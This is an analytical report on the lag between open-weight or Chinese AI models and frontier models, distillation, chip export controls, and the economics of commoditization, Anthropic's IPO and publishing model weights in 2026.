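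Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the followers' lag. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat similar-sized rivals with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's method, so the example gives an upper limit on how much distillation helped. Followers also still need to do their own reinforcement learning.

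The timing of Chinese progress is at best weak evidence of distillation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Chinese models have gained faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could heavy training on tasks like those in the index, or followers' knowledge of which directions work.

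### How far behind are open-weight models?

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the frontier, up from three months in Epoch AI's earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch AI measured the lag as the time since the last date on which no model was clearly ahead of that day's best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The average gap in ECI score also rose slightly, from about 7 points to 8.

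The four-month figure relies on a lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times to allow for measurement error, and counts a follower as having caught up if it scores higher than the leader in at least 5% of the samples. If the follower's main estimate must be higher than the leader's, the lag is six months. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

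*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a newer index from Artificial Analysis, designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. A typical frontier training run takes longer than that, so Moonshot had probably done much of the work before it could see Fable 5.1. The lag grows by a day for each day without a better open-weight release, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag, while Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases.

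Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the leading open models were almost always Meta's until about 2025. Since then they have come from China. This change helps explain why Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, when the average for open-weight models was only three.

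Several people have concluded that open models' lag is disappearing. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's older index had fallen from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a similar trend until it reached zero on the date in the title. But Dborin also gave a reason for doubt, which was that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. When Raschka published on 3 December, the best open-weight model was three months behind.

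Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also found that followers are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they divided the history of language models into three eras, picked benchmarks suited to each, and measured how long open models took to match each era's first important closed model. In the early era, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the reasoning era, they took eight and a half months to match o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

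That trend rests on three points, and the last halving is clear only if Opus 4.5 is the starting point. If it is GPT-5.2, the time fell by about 30%. The leaders also sped up. In the reasoning era, a new frontier model came out every 120 days on average, so a follower that took eight and a half months was about two releases behind by the time it caught up. In the agent era, the average was 51 days, so a follower that took 4.8 months was nearly three releases behind. Releases are a rough unit because some are much bigger steps than others, but followers can match a given model sooner without getting closer to the newest one.

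### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of how far a model trails the leader can differ by several months depending on the test. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. They cover the skills that customers use most, which are fairly easy to train for. The ECI combines more kinds of tests and gives more credit for doing well on hard ones.

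The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the benchmark is public. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model first passed each score threshold an open model did the same. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can train models on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, and its questions may end up in the training data. The true difference between the public and private results may be somewhat smaller, because people with private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside services, some of which run them badly.

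Artificial Analysis saw something similar when it rebuilt its index in October 2026. After the change, 60% of the score came from private tests or tests with unpublished answers, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also has different and often harder tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase.

Hacking skills matter most for safety, and open-weight models have a relatively long lag there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but was nearly seven months behind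 on the simulated networks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it still well behind the strongest American models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no closer to the leading closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with earlier closed models on a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity. The tests differ from AISI's, so the two results don't show whether the lag grew over the summer.

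They do help assess the claim Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later. But scaling01 found no cybersecurity tests among the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Barry's result is within Amodei's range.

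In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which involves reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open models also trailed by about seven months. Six to ten months is therefore a better guess than three for how far followers lag on work they haven't specifically trained for. Staff at SemiAnalysis still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on the firm's own set of benchmarks.

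### What unreleased models add

All these comparisons count from the date a closed model reaches the public, but its developer has had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on the ECI, on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on 1 December, 175 days after the public release and 280 days after Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. The true lag could be shorter than 280 days, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described.

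Followers also have unreleased models, and their release delays partly offset the leader's. Chinese developers are thought to spend less time on safety testing, which would make their delays shorter. Delays at the frontier aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it.

Most measurements also look backward. They are based on when the leader reached the follower's present level, so they leave out any level that no follower has reached yet. A forward-looking measure estimates how long followers will take to reach the leader's present level. In July, scaling01 extended the ECI trends of Chinese models and estimated that the models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The backward-looking lag at the time was about five months.

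Followers may have beaten that forecast. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by early November, seven months after the announcement. But the comparison uses an Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models have tended to look closer to the leading models on that firm's indexes than on the ECI.

### The same lag can hide a growing gap

When frontier progress speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. With a lag of four months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every eight months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

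The present gap on the ECI is 8 points. Ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points, so the gap is equivalent to about 3.4 times as much compute. METR found that Anthropic's pace on a similar index had roughly doubled. If the whole frontier sped up that much and the time lag stayed the same, the gap would widen to about 16 points, equivalent to nearly 12 times as much compute.

Whether the lag stays the same depends on what causes it. AI researchers could shorten the time a follower needs to reconstruct a method, but they can't do much about a shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects that leaders will soon gain more from AI research than followers do, because they can run more copies of better models. That could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same. If the leaders also stopped selling their best models, followers could no longer distil them, just as progress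 was speeding up.

No developer has yet pulled away from its closest rivals. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or 18 without Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's were gaining 14. But in October, the two companies' best public models were one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index. The two indexes use different scales, and the October comparison leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic had better models in-house, and OpenAI had unreleased models too.

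### The compute shortage in China

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than one would expect from their limited compute. A tenfold difference in training compute should produce a gap of about 15 ECI points, but the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only 8 points behind in early 2026. Followers therefore seem to make up for roughly a threefold difference in compute by other means, which fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation. The comparison is rough because the tenfold figure covers all spending on compute, not just training, and because public benchmarks overstate how capable open models are. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about two points below GPT-5, released the previous August, even though Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth of the training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

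China's chip shortage is likely to get worse before it eases. American companies are building data centres that each hold millions of chips. Meanwhile, US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese factories make fewer and less efficient chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that the Horinger data centre, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

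Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Data centres now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips rented abroad.

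Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose a developer is two months behind at each release and releases a model every six months. Its lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a year between releases, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Other Chinese developers will release models in between, but the rule applies to them as well.

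It is too early to see the rule's effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before it started, and models now in training may have used rented chips for months. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. After that, much depends on how fast China's chip production grows, how well the controls work and how much the government spends.

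### Can the leaders stop distillation?

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, and suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. According to a Japanese news report, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models by the end of that week.

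Developers have limited legal protection against distillation. It is unclear whether copyright applies to a model's weights, so companies that object to distillation usually claim that it breaks their terms of service. They can close the account responsible, but by then the customer already has the model's outputs. Distillation is also hard to detect, because a company collecting training data sends many of the same coding and mathematics questions as an ordinary customer.

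A developer can protect its best model more reliably by selling it only to selected customers, or not at all. But it would lose sales, and rivals could still distill the models already on the market or find the same methods themselves.

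## Who profits if rival models become alike?

If rivals match each new model within about half a year, its developer can charge a higher price for it only for that long. A developer could stay ahead for years and still earn little, because the profit would go to whoever owns something that others can't copy.

### How a product becomes a commodity

Commoditization means that rival products become so alike that they compete mainly on price. Suppose two developers sell models that each cost $1 to run on a certain task. The first model saves the customer $10 of work and the second saves $7, so the first developer can charge up to $3 more. If changing models would also cost the customer $2 per task in rewritten software and retraining, the first developer can charge up to $5 more. In general:

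highest price = rival's price + difference in value + cost of switching

The rival can charge as little as $1, its cost of serving the task, which limits the first developer's price to $6. If the rival improves its model until it also saves the customer $10, the limit falls to $3. If the customer then installs software that sends each request to whichever model is cheapest, switching costs nothing and the limit falls to $1. The customer now keeps $9 of the $10 each task is worth. Both developers cover the cost of running their models, but not the cost of training them. If they need the same scarce chips, they bid against each other for them, and part of the customer's $9 goes to the chipmaker.

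Self-improvement could by itself make rival models alike. Suppose several developers' AI systems do all the research, using similar chips and data. If there is a best way to build a model, each system would work towards it, and the developers would end up selling the same product for what it costs to run. They could then earn almost nothing from the AI, even if it were worth trillions to its users.

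That argument holds only if the systems get near the best possible software. That limit is far enough off, on Davidson and Houlden's estimate, that one developer could be well ahead of another for much of the way there. A developer with a brief lead could also use its model to make software or drugs and sell those instead of access to the model.

### Prices have collapsed, but margins have not

The price of running AI has fallen about as fast as we would expect if models were becoming a commodity. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the investment researcher Morningstar that the cost of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September,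 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro still costs half as much as Opus 5.5.

But prices also fall when models get cheaper to run, even if nobody is undercutting anyone. The way to tell the difference is to look at what the seller keeps. Anthropic had to disclose this in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) drew these figures from it, some of them estimates:

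| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |
| Revenue left after partner fees and marketing too | 2% | 66% |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |

If competition had pushed prices down to the cost of serving the models, Anthropic would have earned $2.4 billion instead of $16.3 billion for the same work, and could not have paid for its research from sales. Its margin grew while prices were collapsing, whereas a commodity seller's would have shrunk.

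Some of that margin may come from a shortage of chips rather than customers' attachment to Claude. Anthropic told investors that customers want more than its computing capacity can supply. Neither Anthropic nor a rival gains anything by cutting prices to attract more work when its data centres are full. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand for them about tenfold. Much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered will start arriving in 2027. If Anthropic can keep 85% of its revenue after serving costs once computing is plentiful, that will be much better evidence that its models differ from its rivals'.

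### Why buyers pay for a small lead

Customers compare a model's price with the value of the work, as well as with the prices of other models. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $100 an hour, and a task costs $1 on an open-weight model and $2 on the best closed one. If the closed model saves the programmer six minutes of checking, the employer saves $10 by spending an extra $1. But if the task is sorting emails and both models get it right, the employer gains nothing by paying more.

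Usage figures fit this split. Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many different models, sent more than half of its text to open models in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet according to TechCentral.ie, nearly two-thirds of the spending went to Anthropic. Anthropic's customers must therefore have paid at least about twice as much per token as everyone else on the platform. Cloutier and colleagues also report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the daily volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

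Open-weight models aren't always much cheaper, either. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July and found that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, though DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 90% less. Anyone can host an open-weight model, but running a very large one takes many expensive chips.

A buyer who pays double for a small lead is also likely to leave when someone else takes the lead. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful relative to OpenAI's, and says seasonal effects may also have contributed. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, and open-weight models take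 about six months to catch up. Anthropic causes some of this turnover in models itself, because customers move to the newest Claude whether or not a rival has matched the old one. Still, a company in this position has to win much of its business again with each new model.

### The "no moat" memo

Worries about commoditization predate most of the AI companies' revenue. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Investors use "moat" for an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Meta's LLaMA weights had leaked that March, and hobbyists and academics were improving the model for a few hundred dollars at a time. The researcher expected them to close the remaining gap with proprietary models quickly, and doubted that people would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

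The gap closed more slowly than the memo suggested. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite score for that era's benchmarks, Meta's Llama 2, released that summer, got 40 points against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models took another year to draw level. The author was right that methods would spread and that outsiders would keep catching up. The prediction about payment has failed so far, since Anthropic alone took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But when customers were choosing, the free models were never quite as good at the most valuable work, and the reasoning may yet hold if those models become as good.

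### What stays scarce?

In 2026 the largest profits went to the chipmaker, Nvidia. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion and its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Anthropic, one of the world's fastest-growing buyers of computing power, made an operating loss of $567 million in roughly the same quarter.

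Nvidia is vulnerable to commoditization. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% in the next quarter. Nvidia has also committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of long contracts for memory. Memory makers may therefore be taking a larger cut. Anthropic runs its models on chips from four makers, and its largest set of contracts is for Google's TPUs.

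Distribution also pays well, at least for the cloud companies. Many businesses buy Claude through them, and they take a share. Partner fees and marketing together cost Anthropic about $3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than it spent on serving its customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies sell their own models and could favour them in pricing, placement or access to computing. Amazon and Google have little to fear from either outcome because they supply Anthropic's computing, resell its models and own part of the company. Each held a stake worth over $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's November share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

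OpenAI has had less revenue than Anthropic, even though ChatGPT has had a far larger consumer audience than Claude. OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

Products built around a model seem to matter almost as much as the model. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, but that users had a better experience with Opus because Anthropic had spent longer improving the software that lets the model act as an agent. Among customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the past year, more than half used both direct access to Claude and an Anthropic application in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic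 revised S-1* (2026). A company whose staff have organised their work around Claude Code has more to lose by leaving than one that only sends text to a model.

It is hard to say whether this amounts to a high switching cost. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. That shows how fast they are adopting AI, but they could also be spending more with OpenAI. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, and that five of them provide about a quarter of revenue. Those five can afford to build software that works with several models, and have good reason to.

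The case for trust and customer data rests more on argument than on figures. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says that to build a lasting position with business customers, Anthropic must maintain trust as well as strong performance and improving economics. Rolfes says the next test is whether it can make large, repeatable sales in regulated industries such as financial services and healthcare. Data from customers' work could show a developer where its models fail, but nobody has published an estimate of how much this improves the models. Keeping more of that data can also put customers off. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

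### When revenue feeds capability

A leader can also use its revenue to stay ahead. A more capable model brings in more money, the money buys computing power and data, and those make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the software loop, in which better models improve the algorithms. Their condition for progress to accelerate by itself then has three parts, which in simplified form are:

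software loop + training loop + research loop > 1

The software loop is the product of the three links described earlier, from research to efficiency to capability and back. The strength of the training loop is the percentage by which revenue rises when a developer trains its models with 1% more compute and data. The strength of the research loop is the percentage by which revenue eventually rises when the developer has 1% more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. The condition also assumes that a developer with 1% more revenue adds compute and data 1% faster. Chips are no longer an outside input, because the developer's own sales pay for them. An acceleration of this kind would therefore not be a software intelligence explosion.

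The loops can total more than 1 even if each is too weak alone. The calculation based on staff surveys puts the software loop at about 0.6 at most. If, as an illustration, training with 10% more compute and data raised revenue by 4%, the training loop would add 0.4. With the software loop at 0.6, any contribution from the research loop would then push the total above 1. Five of the quantities in the full condition still need estimates. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calibration, partly because they expect these economic loops to be slower.

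The loop is clearly running at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, its revenue exceeded serving costs by nearly $14 billion, more than twice what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. That compute spending was five times as high as a year earlier. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting self-improvement at the core of the business plan, because Anthropic says in it that the company will lose to rivals if it does not "close the loop".

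A loop that speeds up one company's progress doesn't necessarily widen its lead, because rivals have loops of their own, and some have other sources of money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, with Google about to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Applied to a single company, the condition also assumes that the company's purchases don't drive up the price of chips. That assumption is already in doubt. In the third quarter, Anthropic took on an extra $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs more per unit, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Sacra calculates that revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and the company's operating profit turned into a loss.

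### What should an investor do?

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model that earns $2.5 billion a month above its running costs until a rival matches it. If the rival takes six months, the model earns $15 billion and the developer makes a $5 billion profit. If the rival takes three months, the model earns $7.5 billion and the developer loses $2.5 billion. For someone who expects models to converge, the profit in this example depends on how long the developer's lead lasts.

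Someone who expects a compounding lead would also count the benefit of using the model to research its successor. A run that loses $2.5 billion could then still be the best investment available if it widens the lead. On this view, compute is worth most early, while developers are still competing for the lead, and second place may be worth very little. An investor who agrees should invest heavily and as soon as possible in the developer most likely to win, and accept losses and long contracts in return for guaranteed capacity.

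If models converge, the better investments are in what customers still need when any model will do, such as cheap inference, distribution and useful products. Avoiding depreciation, the loss of value as equipment ages, also becomes important. Suppose a developer leases chips for five years at a fixed price, while the market price of equivalent computing falls by 30% a year. By the start of the fifth year, a rival renting at the market price pays 24% as much. If the price customers pay has fallen to the rival's costs, the developer loses money on every request it serves with the old chips.

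Anthropic has both binding and cancellable contracts for computing capacity. It is leasing TPU capacity from Broadcom for about $161 billion over five-year terms and can't end the leases unless there is a default. Its deal for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity from SpaceX's AI division runs into 2029, but starting in early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice. The Broadcom contract makes sense if computing will be scarce and a lead depends on having it. The right to cancel the SpaceX deal is most valuable if demand disappoints or prices fall.

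Axios expects most institutional investors to effectively hold shares in all the big AI companies. That protects them if one developer wins and they don't know which, but not if all the developers end up selling the same cheap product. To protect against that, they would also need to own companies that sell to AI developers or use their models. By contrast, Brad Gerstner, an early investor in Anthropic, told a conference in November that his firm had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure, and he recommended Anthropic's shares as a way to invest in applications, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is a bet that customers will stay with the product and that chips will become less scarce.

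### The money in 2026

Spending on AI seems to support the compounding view, but it depends on revenue growth that may not continue. In June, Epoch AI projected from the existing trend that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases by November. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in revenue over a full year at its third-quarter pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments. Anthropic can pay easily if revenue keeps growing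 exponentially, but it could struggle if demand for Claude Code is close to saturation.

But a cloud company that expects models to become alike also has good reason to build data centres, because it can rent them to whichever developer has customers. Capital spending therefore shows that companies expect heavy use of AI, but not that they expect one developer to widen its lead over the others.

More of the money is now borrowed. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing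 "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In one example of circular financing that month, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC put $26 billion into Anthropic, which buys chips or computing from several of them.

The $26 billion is under 3% of what Anthropic has promised to spend, so suppliers' money can't be what keeps the company going. The Bank worries that losses would spread through these connections if AI earned less than investors expect. Earnings could fall short even if AI kept improving quickly, because competition between developers might erase their profits. The Bank is warning about the size of the damage, and its warning would be equally reasonable whichever view of AI progress is right.

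Share prices don't settle the question either. The Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributes the change of mood to doubts that returns would justify the spending and debt. Rising interest rates and the election victory of Democrats sceptical of data centres also contributed. Investors who had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October were discussing valuations of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion after a sharp fall on 5 November. Two weeks later the company sold shares at $83, above its planned range, and they ended their first day at $97.17.

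Analysts who had read the same prospectus still disagreed widely. The Tech Portal lists estimates from a fair value of $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Small changes in assumptions can change such estimates greatly. In June, PitchBook (2026) calculated that a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic required gross margins of 40–50% and annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and that margins below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70–81%. Anthropic's present margins are well above the required 40–50%, but its revenue would have to grow another five- to sevenfold to reach the required level.

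Shares would fall if investors came to believe that AI was levelling off, or if they expected it to improve faster than ever with cheap rivals only a few months behind.

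## When does a developer publish a model's weights?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has little control over who runs the model or what they pay for it. Companies still publish when they expect to gain more elsewhere than they lose in sales, and when they have no lead that they expect to keep growing.

### Gains and losses

Publishing a model's weights brings in users quickly. Meta put the weights of Muse Spark Open online on 15 October 2026, and seven hosting services offered the model that day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Outsiders then improve the model at their own expense, for instance by making it run faster on particular chips, and the developer can use those improvements in its own products. Publishing can also help with hiring, since many researchers like others to see and use their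 work. A free model also limits what rivals can charge for one of similar quality.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up revenue, because others can host a copy and sell access to it. A licence can limit the loss. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to Muse Spark Open. But the licence allows distillation, so rivals can train their own models on Muse Spark Open's outputs without paying Meta.

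Publishing a model's weights doesn't bring much relief from regulation. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the exemption excludes models with systemic risk, a category that includes frontier models.

The hardest loss to estimate is the lead that the developer might have had if it had kept the model to itself. Publishing makes sense if:

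gains > lost revenue + help to rivals + p × value of a compounding lead

Here p is the probability that publishing costs the developer a compounding lead it would otherwise have had. As a purely illustrative calculation, suppose that the gains are worth $6 billion, the lost revenue $2 billion, the help to rivals $1 billion and a compounding lead $100 billion. Only p differs between the two columns:

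| | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Lost revenue | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Help to rivals | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Expected loss of a compounding lead | −$1 billion | −$10 billion |
| Net result of publishing | +$2 billion | −$7 billion |

The developer should publish in the first case and not in the second. The decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 3%, and nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to be sure which it is.

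The probability p depends both on whether AI progress will accelerate by itself and on whether the developer's newest model would then give it a lasting lead. Suppose two developers both think there is a 50% chance of acceleration. If it happens, the leading developer expects a one-in-five chance of a lasting lead, while the other, which is further behind, expects one in fifty. Their values of p are 10% and 1%, so the leader withholds its weights and the other publishes, even though they agree on how likely acceleration is. A company that publishes weights therefore doesn't necessarily expect gains to level off, since it may only doubt that it would be the one to gain a lasting lead.

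A company that depends on access fees may not need to consider p. If the lost revenue in the example were $10 billion instead of $2 billion, publishing would leave the company $5 billion worse off even with no chance of a compounding lead.

A developer can also wait to publish a model until it has replaced that model with a better one. It then gives away much less of its lead, but it also gains fewer users, because a rival may have published something better in the meantime.

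### Making complements cheap

In his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*, the programmer Joel Spolsky explained why profitable companies pay for software and then give it away. Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". Microsoft, for example, let any manufacturer license its operating system. The manufacturers competed to make cheaper computers, and nearly everyone who bought one needed Microsoft's system.

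AI models and chips are complements in the same way. If a business is willing to pay $100 for a working AI system and the model costs $40, it can spend at most $60 on computing, but if the model is free, it can spend all $100. Nvidia, which earns its money from chips, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and much of the data used to train them. Free models also let many smaller companies run AI on their own, and those companies can't design their own chips as Google does.

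The argument fits an advertising company slightly less well, because Instagram users don't buy an AI model to go with it. For Meta, a model is mainly an input. Cheap models lower the cost of producing the posts and adverts that Meta earns money by showing. Free models also protect Meta from depending on a rival that could raise prices or restrict what Meta builds. In his August 2026 essay on the future of AI, Zuckerberg presents open models as a way to spread power and doesn't discuss these commercial benefits. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", which had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

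If a company sells access to its model, the model is its product, and giving it away would destroy the business. By Spolsky's reasoning, such a company should want cheap chips instead.

A company can also make models cheaper by cutting its own prices, so Spolsky's point doesn't fully explain why it would publish weights. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta did this with Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. Near rivals charged between $25 and $50 per million output tokens, and Meta charged a fraction of that. Zuckerberg called other labs' pricing "very extreme". Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, so it can push rivals' prices down without publishing the weights. Publishing them goes further because other companies can then offer the same model at prices they set themselves, even if Meta later raises its own.

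Meta and Nvidia both benefit from cheap models that complement their main businesses, but faster progress would weaken this reason to publish weights more for Meta than for Nvidia. If better models speed up research, Nvidia can sell more chips to everyone, including the leading developer. Meta would have to weigh its savings from cheaper models against the possibility that models had become more valuable than its advertising business.

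### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg explained why in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so publishing them didn't undercut its revenue. He wanted Meta to avoid restrictions like those Apple places on apps, and he expected outsiders to make Llama cheaper and better. He also applied the levelling-off view to weights, arguing that AI was so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best.

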